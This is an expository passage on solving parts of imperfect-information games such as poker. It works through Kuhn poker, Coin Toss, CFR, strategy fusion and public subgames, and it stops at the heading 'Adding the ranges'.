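# Solving part of a game with hidden information: why subgames cannot be solved alone, and how public subgames and continual resolving address it

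## Hidden-information games and the textbook subgame

A game has hidden information, which game theorists call imperfect information, when a player sometimes has to act without knowing everything that has happened so far. Poker is the standard example, because each player holds cards the opponent cannot see. Chess and Go have perfect information, because both players see the whole position.

Subgame solving means computing good play for one part of a game while leaving the rest aside. Chess programs depend on it, since the best move depends only on the current position and what can follow from it. In poker, the same shortcut can produce badly flawed play. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) introduced the first technique for splitting up games with hidden information that kept theoretical guarantees. Most work since then concerns two-player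 games and has been tested mainly on poker.

### Trees, information sets and strategies

Game theorists draw a sequential game as a tree. Each node is a history, the sequence of all moves made since the start, including hidden ones. At each history where the game continues, either a player or chance picks the next action. Chance picks with fixed probabilities that everyone knows, as when cards are dealt from a shuffled deck. A terminal history ends the game and determines the payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, the payoffs always add to zero, so one player wins what the other loses.

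*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) uses Kuhn poker as an example small enough to work through by hand. The deck holds a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player either checks (adds nothing) or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player either checks too, which ends the hand, or bets, and the first player must then call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains one chip after two checks or a fold, and two chips after a call. The six possible deals and five complete betting sequences give 30 terminal histories.

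In Kuhn poker, a player holding the Queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the Jack or the King. An information set is the set of all histories that one player cannot tell apart, given what that player has seen and done. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, six for each player. The usual theory assumes perfect recall, which means players never forget their own actions or observations.

A behaviour strategy gives a probability for each action at each information set. The probabilities must be the same at every history in a set, because the player cannot tell those histories apart. The table shows one pair of strategies for Kuhn poker, with one cell for each of the twelve information sets.

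| Card | First player's opening move | First player, facing a bet after checking | Second player, facing a check | Second player, facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bet 1/3 of the time | fold | bet 1/3 of the time | fold |
| Queen | check | call 2/3 of the time | check | call 1/3 of the time |
| King | bet | call | bet | call |

### Equilibrium and exploitability

A best response to a strategy is a strategy that does best against it. Two players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. The table shows one such pair. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the first player in Kuhn poker has a family of equilibrium strategies, which differ in how often that player bluffs with the Jack (from never to a third of the time), while the second player has only one equilibrium strategy.

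John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game has a single value, an average result that either player can secure by playing an equilibrium strategy, no matter what the other does. In Kuhn poker the value is −1/18 of a chip per hand for the first player. Someone who alternates seats and plays an equilibrium strategy in both cannot lose on average. They may not win much from a weak opponent, though, because an equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit mistakes. Hidden information also makes randomness necessary, because a poker player who always played the same hand the same way would reveal information about their cards. Perfect-information games always have an optimal strategy that uses no randomness.

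Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of the guarantee. In the notation of *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), player $i$'s strategy $\sigma_i$ has exploitability

$$u_i(\sigma^*) - u_i(\sigma_i, BR(\sigma_i)),$$

where $u_i$ is the player's expected payoff, $\sigma^*$ is an equilibrium and $BR(\sigma_i)$ is the opponent's best response. Suppose the first player follows the table but never bets the Jack. A bet now always means a King, so the second player's best response is to fold the Queen every time. The first player's average loss rises from 1/18 to 1/9 of a chip, and the exploitability is the difference, 1/18. (Some authors, Burch and colleagues among them, average this quantity over the two players.)

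### Reach probability and counterfactual value

The reach probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of all the moves that lead to it:

$$\pi^\sigma(h) = \prod_{h' \cdot a \,\sqsubseteq\, h} \sigma(h', a).$$

Here $h' \cdot a$ runs over every step on the way to $h$, including chance moves. In one history, the first player gets the Jack, the second gets the Queen, the first bets and the second calls. The deal has probability 1/6 and the table gives 1/3 for each of the two actions, so the reach probability is 1/6 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/54. The reach probability is the product of player $i$'s own contribution, $\pi_i^\sigma(h)$, and the contribution of chance and the opponent, $\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)$. In this example, the first player contributes 1/3, and chance and the second player together contribute 1/18.

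Counterfactual value leaves out the player's own contribution. It is what a player would get at an information set $I$ after deliberately playing to reach it, weighted by the chance that the deal and the opponent allow it:

$$v_i^\sigma(I) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}^\sigma(h) \sum_{z} \pi^\sigma(h, z)\, u_i(z).$$

The inner sum runs over the terminal histories $z$ that can follow $h$, and $\pi^\sigma(h,z)$ is the probability of reaching $z$ from $h$. We find the value of a single action by assuming that the player takes it for certain at $I$.

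The second player holds a Queen and faces a bet. The opponent could have the Jack, with weight 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18, or the King, with weight 1/6 × 1 = 1/6. Calling wins two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King, so its counterfactual value is 2/18 − 2/6 = −2/9. Folding loses one chip against either card, so its value is −(1/18 + 1/6), also −2/9. Because the two values are equal, the second player can mix the actions in equilibrium. Dividing by the total weight of 2/9 gives the ordinary average, a loss of one chip, and some papers quote counterfactual values in that form.

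The "counterfactual" part matters at information sets that a player avoids. In the table, the first player always bets the King and so never faces a bet after checking it. That information set adds nothing to the player's expected payoff, but its counterfactual value is still positive. After a check, the second player would bet the Jack a third of the time and never bet the Queen, so a call is worth 1/6 × 1/3 × 2 = 1/9.

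### Backward induction and independent subtrees

Perfect-information games need none of this weighting, because backward induction solves them. The method starts at the last decisions, picks the best action at each, records the resulting payoff at that node and then moves one step up the tree. Streufert (2023), in *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game*, illustrates it with a firm considering whether to enter a market. If the firm enters, the incumbent gets 3 from a price war and 2 from peace, so it fights. The entrant would get −1 from a price war and 0 from staying out, so it stays out. The incumbent's best response to entry does not depend on how likely entry was.

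In a perfect-information game, once play has reached a position, the strategies in other branches don't affect its value, so a solver can treat the subtree below it as a complete game. This reduces the memory needed. Burch and colleagues consider a game with $S$ states, split halfway to the end. The top part, which they call the trunk, has on the order of $\sqrt{S}$ states, and so does each subtree below it. A solver that handles one piece at a time therefore needs storage of order $\sqrt{S}$ instead of $S$. For checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ states, that would be about 20 billion. Splitting the pieces repeatedly reduces the requirement to the length of the game. Methods of this kind were used to solve checkers in 2007. Two-player limit hold'em, a poker game with fewer states than checkers, was still unsolved when Burch and colleagues wrote, because the available algorithms had to store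 the whole strategy.

### Selten's subgame, and why poker has almost none

The textbook definition of a subgame comes from the economist Reinhard Selten. According to *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022), he wanted to exclude equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. A subgame starts at a history that is alone in its information set, so the player to move knows which history has been reached. It contains everything that can follow, and if it contains one history from an information set, it must contain all of them. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a strategy profile that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. In chess, every position starts a subgame, and subgame perfection gives the same answer as backward induction.

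By this definition, the only subgame of Kuhn poker is the whole game. If the first player is dealt the Jack and the second the Queen, no subgame can start after the deal, because the first player cannot tell this history from the one in which the second has the King. No subgame can start after the first player bets either, because the second player cannot tell whether the first has the Jack or the King. Starting halfway through the deal, when only the first player's Jack has been dealt, would split one of the second player's information sets. The subtree would include the history in which the first player bets with the Jack against the Queen, but not the one in which the first player bets with the King against the Queen.

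The same problem arises on a larger scale with a full deck. In Texas hold'em, a player who has seen only their own two private cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands, and 990 remain possible after all five shared cards are dealt. The problem disappears only in trivial cases, such as when both players have already bet everything and no decisions remain.

Subgame perfection therefore gives a poker player almost no help. If a game has no proper subgame, every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect, as the textbook *Game Theory* (2015) points out. Streufert proves theorems that divide games at the roots of Selten's subgames, and calls the results vacuous when the only such root is the start of the game.

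Backward induction also has nowhere to start, because even a decision that ends the hand can depend on an earlier choice. When a player with the Queen faces a bet, the right response depends on how the first player would play the Jack, even though the first player may not hold it. If the first player always bets the Jack, calling is worth 0 and folding −1/3. If the first player never does, calling is worth −1/3 and folding −1/6. Fixing that earlier choice and solving the rest alone does not, in general, give sound play. Later work replaced Selten's definition with the public subgame, which in poker starts from the bets and face-up cards and keeps every possible private deal together.

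### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Poker researchers long avoided the difficulty by solving the entire tree at once, mainly with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2008. Two strategies play each other over many iterations. After each iteration, the algorithm computes the regret for every action at every information set, which is the counterfactual value of always taking that action minus the current strategy's value. It adds up these regrets and sets the next strategy's probabilities in proportion to the positive totals, a rule called regret matching. For example, if the second player starts by calling with the Queen half the time against an opponent who always bets both the Jack and the King, calling is worth 0, folding −1/3 and the mixture −1/6. Calling therefore has a regret of +1/6 and folding −1/6, so on the next iteration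 the player always calls with the Queen. Because the opponent also adjusts, the current strategies may keep oscillating, but their average over all iterations approaches equilibrium. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) gives a bound of $\Delta\sqrt{|A|}\sqrt{T}$ on total regret at an information set after $T$ iterations, where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs and $|A|$ the number of actions, so average regret shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. If neither player's average regret exceeds $\epsilon$, neither can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by deviating from the average strategies. In the tests in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, CFR gets exploitability on Kuhn poker below 0.01 within 930 iterations, and a faster variant called CFR+ needs 340.

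### Heads-up no-limit hold'em

Most of the research uses heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid et al., 2017) gives the rules of the competition version. Each player starts every hand with 20,000 chips. One must put in a small blind of 50 and the other a big blind of 100, and they swap roles after each hand. Each receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three shared cards are then dealt face up (the flop), followed by a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each of these stages. A player can fold, call or raise, and a raise can be any whole number of chips from a set minimum up to everything the player has left. If nobody folds, the player with the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five shared ones wins the pot.

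Researchers measure both results and exploitability in poker in milli-big-blinds (mbb), or thousandths of a big blind, per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand on average, 1,000 as the big blind and 500 as the small blind. Professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb per hand.

Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted 6.3 × 10¹⁶⁴ histories and 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ information sets in this version. Merging strategically identical card combinations leaves about 2.8 × 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Much of the game's size comes from the number of bet sizes players can choose. Reducing the blinds to 1 and 2 and the stacks to 400 keeps the stacks at 200 big blinds but allows fewer bet sizes, which cuts the number of histories to about 1.4 × 10⁵¹. Standard CFR stores two numbers for every action at every information set. This takes 523 terabytes for limit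 hold'em, a game with fixed bet sizes that researchers essentially solved in 2015. The no-limit competition game would need about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes, far more than any hardware could store.

Programmers usually got around this through abstraction. They grouped similar hands together, allowed only a few bet sizes and solved the resulting smaller game. Johanson argues that little is lost by treating bets of 99 and 101 as bets of 100 when the stack is 20,000. They then translated the solution back to the real game to get a blueprint, which is a strategy for the whole game, usually approximate, that later search tries to improve.

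Abstraction has to reduce some 10¹⁶⁰ situations to about 10¹⁴, and Moravčík and colleagues think this loss of information is probably why such programs trailed expert humans. One of them, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb per hand in 2015. Moravčík and colleagues also cite tests of four abstraction-based programs against an opponent with full access to their action probabilities. All four lost more than 3,000 mbb per hand, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand, and the 2016 version of Slumbot lost 4,020. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* that their company's agent, which works out its strategy during play, beat Slumbot in 2022 by 194 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands.

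## Why the current position cannot be solved alone

A program that computes its strategy during play can work on only the current hand instead of the whole game. The obvious ways of doing this all fail in poker, and fixing one problem tends to reveal another.

### Guessing the hidden cards

One approach, called Perfect Information Monte Carlo search (PIMC), is to fill in the hidden cards at random, solve the resulting perfect-information game, repeat this for many deals and pick the move with the best average result. It has done well in some card games. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) describes its first big success as the bridge program GIB, which appeared in 1998 and was roughly as strong as human experts by 2001. The paper also quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which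 calls the method "averaging over clairvoyancy" and gives an example in which it recommends a course of action that "no sane person would follow".

The problem is that every card is visible in the solving step, so the best move there may depend on cards that the real player cannot see. *Time and Space* (Burch, 2017) gives an example from Kuhn poker. Analysing each deal separately might lead a player to bet the Queen when the opponent has the Jack and check it when the opponent has the King. The player cannot follow that plan, because the two deals belong to the same information set.

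Ian Frank and David Basin named this error strategy fusion in 1998. Long and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between two opening moves. The safe move earns 1 for certain. The risky move leads to a second choice, in which one option earns 1 in world A and loses 1 in world B, while the other does the reverse. In each sampled world the winning option is known, so the risky move also appears to earn 1, and PIMC may well choose it. The real player has to guess and averages 0 if the two worlds are equally likely. Sampling more worlds doesn't help, because the same overestimate occurs in all of them. The error is harmless when the overrated move is still the best one, as the risky move would be if the safe move lost 1.

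Frank and Basin called a second error non-locality. It concerns what a player can learn from the moves an opponent did not make. In Long and colleagues' example, there are again two worlds, and only the first player knows which one is real. The first player has a move that wins at once in world A but loses at once in world B, so they play it in A and do something else in B. A second player who gets a turn can therefore be sure of being in world B and choose the right reply. PIMC still samples both worlds and ends up choosing at random, because the first player's win in world A lies outside the part of the tree it searches.

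The cost of these errors varies a good deal. Frank, Basin and Matsubara (1998), in *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*, tested sampling on a large database of bridge problems, and it solved 66% of them. Their own method, payoff-reduction minimaxing, solved over 95% and helped them find five errors in the expert text behind the database. In ordinary play the loss can be tiny. Long and colleagues looked at 3,000 endings in Skat, a three-player card game, in which the result was still open with three tricks left. PIMC's mistakes cost 0.42 tournament points per deal compared with a solution computed by CFR, but only about 15% of deals are still open at that stage. Over a tournament of 180 deals the loss comes to about 11 points, while luck produces a standard deviation of 778. (This covers only the last three tricks, and CFR has no guarantee of finding optimal play with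 three players.)

PIMC is less suited to poker than to bridge and Skat. In those games, every card played narrows down what the other players can hold, whereas a bet in poker reveals no card directly. Long and colleagues also ran PIMC against equilibrium play on artificial game trees, generating 10,000 trees for each combination of settings. PIMC did worst where players could often still change the result with the last move. They suggest this is probably because early decisions then look unimportant, since a player who could see everything could always put things right later.

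### Hands the player does not hold

Making a single plan for all the deals that look the same to a player avoids strategy fusion. The plan still fails if it considers only the player's actual hand, because the opponent has to allow for every hand the player might have.

*Mixture of Public and Private Distributions in Imperfect Information Games* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) shows the problem in a tiny version of Liar's Dice. Two players each roll a two-sided die in secret, and the first player then announces "I have a one" or "I have a two". Suppose the first player has rolled a one. Every sampled world that fits this player's information contains that roll, and the opponent can see it in each of them, so announcing a two always loses and the player never lies. After enough games, the opponent learns that an announced two is always genuine. Lying looks worthwhile only when the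 calculation includes worlds in which the first player rolled a two, which the first player knows are false but the opponent does not.

Burch gives a poker example that shows where a bluff's profit comes from. One player has the Jack or the King with equal probability, the opponent always has the Queen, and both know this. Checking the Jack loses one chip. A bet wins one chip if the opponent folds. If the opponent calls, the bettor wins two chips with the King and loses two with the Jack. The player always bets the King and has to decide how often to bluff with the Jack.

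If the player never bluffs, the opponent folds to every bet and the player averages 0. If the player always bluffs, the opponent always calls and the average is again 0. Bluffing a third of the time earns an average of 1/3 of a chip, whatever the opponent does. In equilibrium the opponent calls two-thirds of the time, which makes betting the Jack worth 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 2 = −1, the same as checking it. A player who considered only the Jack would therefore see no reason to bluff. The gain comes entirely from the King, which now wins 5/3 chips on average instead of 1 because the opponent no longer folds to every bet.

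*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* uses an even simpler game, Coin Toss. A fair coin lands Heads or Tails, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 then chooses Sell or Play. Selling is worth 0.5 to player 1 if the coin shows Heads and −0.5 if it shows Tails. After Play, player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. Player 2 always receives the opposite of player 1's payoff. (Player 2 may also forfeit, which gives player 1 the 1 whatever the coin shows and is never a good idea.)

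Let $p_H$ be the probability that player 1 chooses Play with Heads, and $p_T$ the probability of choosing it with Tails. The average contribution from selling is

$$\tfrac12(1-p_H)(0.5) + \tfrac12(1-p_T)(-0.5) = \frac{p_T-p_H}{4}.$$

After Play, player 2's best response is to guess whichever side player 1 plays more often, which contributes $-\tfrac12|p_H-p_T|$. In total, player 1 can count on

$$\frac{p_T-p_H}{4}-\frac{|p_H-p_T|}{2}.$$

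This is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and negative otherwise. Player 1 must therefore choose Play equally often with both coins. Always selling, always playing and playing half the time are all optimal, as long as Player 1 does the same with both coins. Player 1 therefore can't work out how often to play with Heads without also deciding how often to play with Tails.

Planning for each coin separately can easily break this rule. Against player 2's equilibrium guesses, Play and Sell are equally good for player 1 with either coin. A planner who settles each tie separately might therefore choose Play on Heads and Sell on Tails. Each choice is fine on its own, but the combination lets player 2 infer Heads whenever player 1 chooses Play. Player 2 then guesses Heads every time, so player 1 loses 1 with Heads and 0.5 with Tails, an average of −0.75, when equilibrium play would break even.

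In poker, the value of an action depends on how often the player chooses it and the alternatives, whereas a good chess move is good no matter how often a player chooses it. Facebook AI makes this comparison in its announcement of Pluribus, a program that Brown and Sandholm (2019) built for six-player no-limit hold'em and that beat elite professionals. According to a description in *Let's Read*, Pluribus deals with this by first calculating what it would do with every hand it could be holding, and only then acting on the hand it has.

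### What the opponent could have had instead

After player 1 chooses Play in Coin Toss, player 2 faces what looks like a complete small game, with one hidden coin, two possible guesses and a stake of 1. But the Sell option that player 1 turned down still affects how player 2 should guess, so guessing each side half the time is a mistake, even though it seems natural.

Suppose player 2 guesses Heads with probability $q$. Play is then worth $1-2q$ to player 1 with Heads and $2q-1$ with Tails, while selling is worth 0.5 and −0.5. At $q = 1/4$ the two options are equal for each coin, and player 1 averages 0 whatever they do. If player 2 guesses Heads more often than that, player 1 sells with Heads, plays with Tails and averages

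$$\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(2q-1)=q-\tfrac14.$$

If player 2 guesses Heads less often, player 1 does the opposite and averages $\tfrac14-q$. Player 2's expected loss against a best response is therefore $|q-\tfrac14|$, which is zero only if player 2 guesses Heads 25% of the time and Tails 75%. Player 2 loses an average of 0.25 per game by guessing evenly and 0.75 by always guessing Heads.

Player 2 guesses Tails more often than Heads because player 1's alternative to playing is worse with Tails. Selling Tails loses 0.5, so player 1 would play it if that gave a better expected result, and player 2 has to guess Tails often enough that it doesn't. With Heads, player 2 can let player 1 earn 0.5 on average by playing, because player 1 could get that much by selling.

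If the two Sell values are swapped, so that Heads sells for −0.5 and Tails for 0.5, player 2 should now guess Heads 75% of the time. This is true even though everything after Play stays the same, including the possible coins, the guesses and the payoffs. The table also includes a version in which selling is worth 0 with either coin.

| Sell value with Heads | Sell value with Tails | Best probability of guessing Heads | Cost to player 2 of guessing Heads 25% of the time |
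|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 25% | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.5 |

Analyzing the Play subgame alone cannot distinguish these three games. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* describes this as the central challenge of games with hidden information.

The same thing happens in Burch's poker example. The opponent with the Queen calls two-thirds of the time because this makes betting the Jack worth −1, the same as checking it. If checking the Jack lost only half a chip, the opponent would need to call only half the time to remove the incentive to bluff, and calling more often would let the King win too much. The payoffs after a bet are the same in both versions. Only the value of checking, an action the bettor did not take, is different.

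### Correct beliefs are not enough

Giving the solver better information about how play reached the subgame doesn't guarantee sound play, even if that information includes player 1's strategy. With that strategy, the solver can use Bayes' rule to calculate exactly how likely each hidden state is and look for the best reply. This would fix the example of non-locality, since the second player could then tell which world was real.

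Rock-paper-scissors shows why the current position cannot be solved alone. Players normally choose at the same moment, but the game is strategically the same if player 1 chooses first and keeps the choice secret. Burch and colleagues split this version into a trunk, which contains player 1's choice, and a subgame, which contains player 2's. Suppose player 1 follows the equilibrium strategy and picks each option a third of the time, and player 2 correctly believes that each is equally likely. Every reply then has an average payoff of 0, so "always rock" is a best response, and a solver could reasonably return it. But if player 1 switches to paper, player 2 loses 1 every time.

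Suppose player 2 chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. Player 1 earns $s-p$ by playing rock, $r-s$ by playing paper and $p-r$ by playing scissors. These three amounts add up to zero, so player 1's equal mixture earns 0 against every strategy and gives player 2 no reason to prefer one strategy to another. But player 2 needs to minimize the largest of the three amounts, which is 0 only when $r = p = s$.

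Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, use this example to rule out some simpler explanations of why solving an endgame alone can fail. In a game with several equilibria, a solver might combine the start of one with the end of another. It might also choose solutions for different endgames that don't balance each other. Neither can happen in rock-paper-scissors, which has only one equilibrium and one endgame. The trunk strategy and the endgame solution in the example are also both exact, so more computing power would not help.

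Coin Toss has the same weakness. If player 1 chooses Play equally often with both coins, then after Play, player 2 correctly believes that Heads and Tails are equally likely, and every guess has an average payoff of 0. But only the 25/75 mixture of guesses is safe if player 1 changes strategy.

Ganzfried and Sandholm point out that rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case, because player 1 makes no moves inside the endgame. At the other extreme is a game where player 1 first chooses openly between several separate games, each with its own hidden information. Solving the chosen game alone is then sound, because player 2 can see which one it is and nothing secret has happened before it starts.

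Most games fall somewhere in between, and Ganzfried and Sandholm give a condition under which solving the endgame alone does little harm. Suppose that every strategy with exploitability above $\epsilon$ in the full game also has exploitability above $\delta$ within the endgame. Then solving the endgame to within $\delta$ gives a strategy that is within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium in the full game. In other words, if an opponent could punish every serious mistake using only moves inside the endgame, the solver will avoid those mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, $\epsilon$ has to be 1 however small $\delta$ is, because all of the punishment comes from player 1's earlier choice. Ganzfried and Sandholm call the result "admittedly somewhat trivial", and the condition is hard to check in a game as large as hold'em, because it requires knowing how exploitable each endgame strategy is in the full game.

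They used endgame solving in no-limit hold'em anyway. Their program took the probabilities of each player's hands from a precomputed strategy and solved the last betting round during play, in finer detail than was possible in the original calculation. This improved its results against the strongest programs from the 2013 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Later work calls this approach unsafe subgame solving, because it often helps but is not guaranteed to. Good results against particular opponents are also weak evidence of how the program would do against one trying to exploit it.

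Brown and Sandholm describe a similar problem for the first player in rock-paper-scissors. Their example is a program that looks one move ahead and scores each option by what it would earn against an equilibrium opponent. Rock, paper and scissors all score 0, so the program may play rock every time, and an opponent who adjusts will play paper. They conclude that the usual search method for perfect-information games is "fundamentally broken" for games with hidden information.

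### The opponent's earlier choices

In both Coin Toss and rock-paper-scissors, player 1 can exploit player 2's subgame strategy by changing a decision made before the subgame. If player 2 guesses Heads too often, player 1 plays only when the coin is Tails. If player 2 always chooses rock, player 1 switches to paper. The probabilities of the hidden states depend on player 1's strategy, and player 1 has a reason to change it once player 2's replies change. Player 2 therefore cannot treat those probabilities as fixed, the way a chess player can treat the current positions of the pieces as fixed.

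Counterfactual values make this precise. The opponent's expected payoff from entering a subgame is

$$\sum_I \pi_{\text{opp}}(I)\,v_{\text{opp}}(I),$$

where $I$ runs over the opponent's information sets at the start of the subgame, $\pi_{\text{opp}}(I)$ is the opponent's own contribution to the probability of reaching each one, and $v_{\text{opp}}(I)$ is its counterfactual value. A solver that works from fixed beliefs keeps the total low for one particular set of reach probabilities. It can do this while leaving some of the individual values high. When player 2 always plays rock, Burch and colleagues calculate, player 1's values for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and −1. With probabilities of a third each these add up to 0, so the solver has nothing to correct. Player 1 can then put all the probability on paper and collect 1. If player 2 plays the equilibrium strategy, all three values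 are 0, and changing the probabilities gains nothing.

Chess players can also change their earlier moves in response to what will happen later, but a chess position can still be solved alone because it has a single value. In a game with hidden information, the opponent has a separate value for each private holding, and lowering one can raise another. In Coin Toss, Play is worth $1-2q$ to player 1 with Heads and $2q-1$ with Tails, so when player 2 changes $q$ to lower one value, the other rises by the same amount. The best $q$ depends on what player 1 could have earned elsewhere with Heads and with Tails, and the subgame does not contain that information.

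The problem of unheld hands comes from the same dependence, except that the opponent responds by changing a later decision instead of an earlier one. When player 1 plays only with Heads, player 2 takes advantage by changing the guess. In a longer game, the two kinds of response depend on each other. As Moravčík and colleagues explain, a player has to infer the opponent's cards from the opponent's actions, but what those actions reveal depends on what the opponent has inferred from the player's actions. CFR handles this circularity by adjusting both players' strategies together.

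Unlike the other failures, strategy fusion can occur without an opponent. A person playing alone, trying to find a ball under one of two cups, would make this error by assuming they will know which cup to lift. Requiring one plan per information set prevents it. The other failures remain even when every player follows that rule, because they come from treating the opponent's strategy outside the subgame as fixed.

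## From positions to public subgames

A subgame for poker has to keep every information set whole, so Burch and colleagues let a subgame start from many histories at once. Their subgame contains those histories and everything that can follow them. If it contains a history, it also contains every other history that at least one player cannot tell apart from it.

### What players know between turns

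Standard game trees define information sets only for the player whose turn it is, which isn't enough to determine where a subgame can start. Suppose player 1 sees a hidden coin and makes a move, then a referee turns the coin face up and player 2 replies. Each player knows how the coin landed when they act, so no ordinary information set contains both a Heads history and a Tails history. A subgame could therefore start with Heads alone before the referee reveals the coin, even though player 2 doesn't yet know which side came up.

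Burch and colleagues therefore use augmented information sets, which also describe what players know when it is not their turn. Each history has a list, for each player, of the information sets that player has visited and the action they took at each. Two histories belong to the same augmented information set for a player if that player's list is the same in both. In the coin example, player 2 has not acted yet, so their list is empty for both Heads and Tails, and the two histories belong to the same augmented information set for player 2.

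At the start of the rock-paper-scissors subgame, player 2 has a single information set. Player 1 remembers their own choice and so has three augmented information sets, one each for rock, paper and scissors. Each of player 1's three counterfactual values is for one of these sets.

### Growing the set step by step

The common-knowledge closure of the current information set is the smallest set of histories that could start a subgame around it. It includes every history in the information set, plus any history that either player could confuse with one already included, added repeatedly until none remain.

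In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player has bet and the second player holds the King. Each deal in the table shows the first player's card followed by the second player's.

| Round | Deals added | Reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | JK, QK | The second player sees only their own King | 2 |
| 1 | JQ, QJ | A first player with the Jack can't rule out the Queen, and one with the Queen can't rule out the Jack | 4 |
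| 2 | KQ, KJ | A second player with the Queen or the Jack can't rule out the King | 6 |
| 3 | none | Every possible deal is already included | 6 |

The last two deals are needed even though the second player is holding the King and knows that the first player can't have it. A first player with the Jack has to consider that the second player might have the Queen, and a second player with the Queen would worry that the first player has the King. What the first player does with the Jack depends on how the second player would respond with the Queen.

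Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, describe the rounds as levels of knowledge. The second player knows that the deal is one of the first two. The second player also knows that the first player knows it is one of the four in the table after round 1. At the next level, the second player knows that the first player knows that the second player knows it is one of the six, which rules out nothing. The closure is the set we reach when further levels add no more deals.

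The same reasoning shows where Kuhn poker can be split. Burch (2017) explains that a subgame starting right after the deal must include all six deals. Once the first player has acted, there can be two separate subgames, one after a check and one after a bet, because both players saw the action. Under Selten's definition, the only subgame is the whole game.

If the deal counts as a single step, Kuhn poker has 25 histories at which the hand is still going on. One comes before the deal, and the other 24 form four groups of six: after the deal, after a check, after a bet, and after a check followed by a bet. The opening history and these four groups are the game's five public states. Together they form a public tree, which shows the game as a spectator who can't see the cards would follow it.

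The closure is needed only at the start of a subgame. Schmid proves that applying it to later histories adds nothing from outside the subgame, because players with perfect recall never confuse two histories they could tell apart earlier.

### Common knowledge and public information

A program doesn't have to use the smallest possible set. *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý, 2019) defines a public partition as any division of the unfinished histories into groups that form a tree and never separate histories that a player cannot tell apart. The closures give the finest such partition. Coarser partitions are also valid, including one that treats the whole game as a single public state. Finer partitions give smaller subgames, which are easier to solve, but finding the finest one can be difficult.

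Schmid gives an example in which the closure and the public state differ. Only four deals are possible: both players get an Ace, both get a King, both get a Queen, or the first gets a King and the second an Ace. If the first player has a Queen, the closure contains only the Queen–Queen deal. If the first player has an Ace, so does the second, but the second can't rule out that the first has a King, and a first player with a King can't rule out that the second has one too. The closure therefore contains the other three deals. All four deals belong to the same public state because no public information separates them.

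Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, explain the difference. A fact is common knowledge if all the players know it, all know that they all know it, and so on. It is public if they learned it in a way that makes this obvious, as when a dealer turns a card face up. With the Queen–Queen deal, both players can work out that it is common knowledge, but only by reasoning about each other. Such reasoning can be costly, so Kovařík and colleagues recommend splitting games by public information in most cases. In ordinary poker the two methods give the same sets. (They credit Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, with the first definition of public sets in research on CFR.)

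Outside poker, it can be unclear where a public state begins. Šustr and colleagues mention phantom games, in which a player may learn that it is their turn without learning how many illegal moves the opponent tried first. An augmented information set can then contain both a history and a continuation of it. They therefore start the subgame from the earliest histories in the set.

### Recording who saw what

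Augmented information sets have a weakness that appears even in Kuhn poker. When the first player is about to open, the second player has seen a card but not acted, so the second player's list is empty for all six deals, as if they hadn't looked at the card. This does no harm here because the closure contains all six deals anyway.

Kovarik and Lisy (2019), in *Problems with the EFG formalism*, compare this to a player who enters the room only for their own turns, hears from a referee what has happened, acts and leaves. They show that in a limit hold'em hand where both players make only the standard bets, the definition gives five public states rather than the 12 one would expect, and their boundaries don't match the betting rounds.

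The standard game tree doesn't contain enough information to determine the public states. Kovařík and colleagues construct two games with the same tree and the same ordinary information sets but different public states. The public states differ because the player waiting to move knows different things in each game.

A factored-observation stochastic game is a model that records observations as they happen. After every move, each player receives a private observation and everyone receives the same public one. In poker, a player's own cards are private observations, while bets and face-up cards are public. A public state in this model is a sequence of public observations. A player's information set depends on their own actions and everything they have observed, including all the public observations. Two histories that a player can't tell apart must therefore have the same sequence of public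 observations, so every information set lies within a single public state and no public subgame can split it.

The model can represent any standard game with perfect recall in which players can keep track of time. Kovařík and colleagues argue that this covers every game people play against each other.

### Adding the ranges

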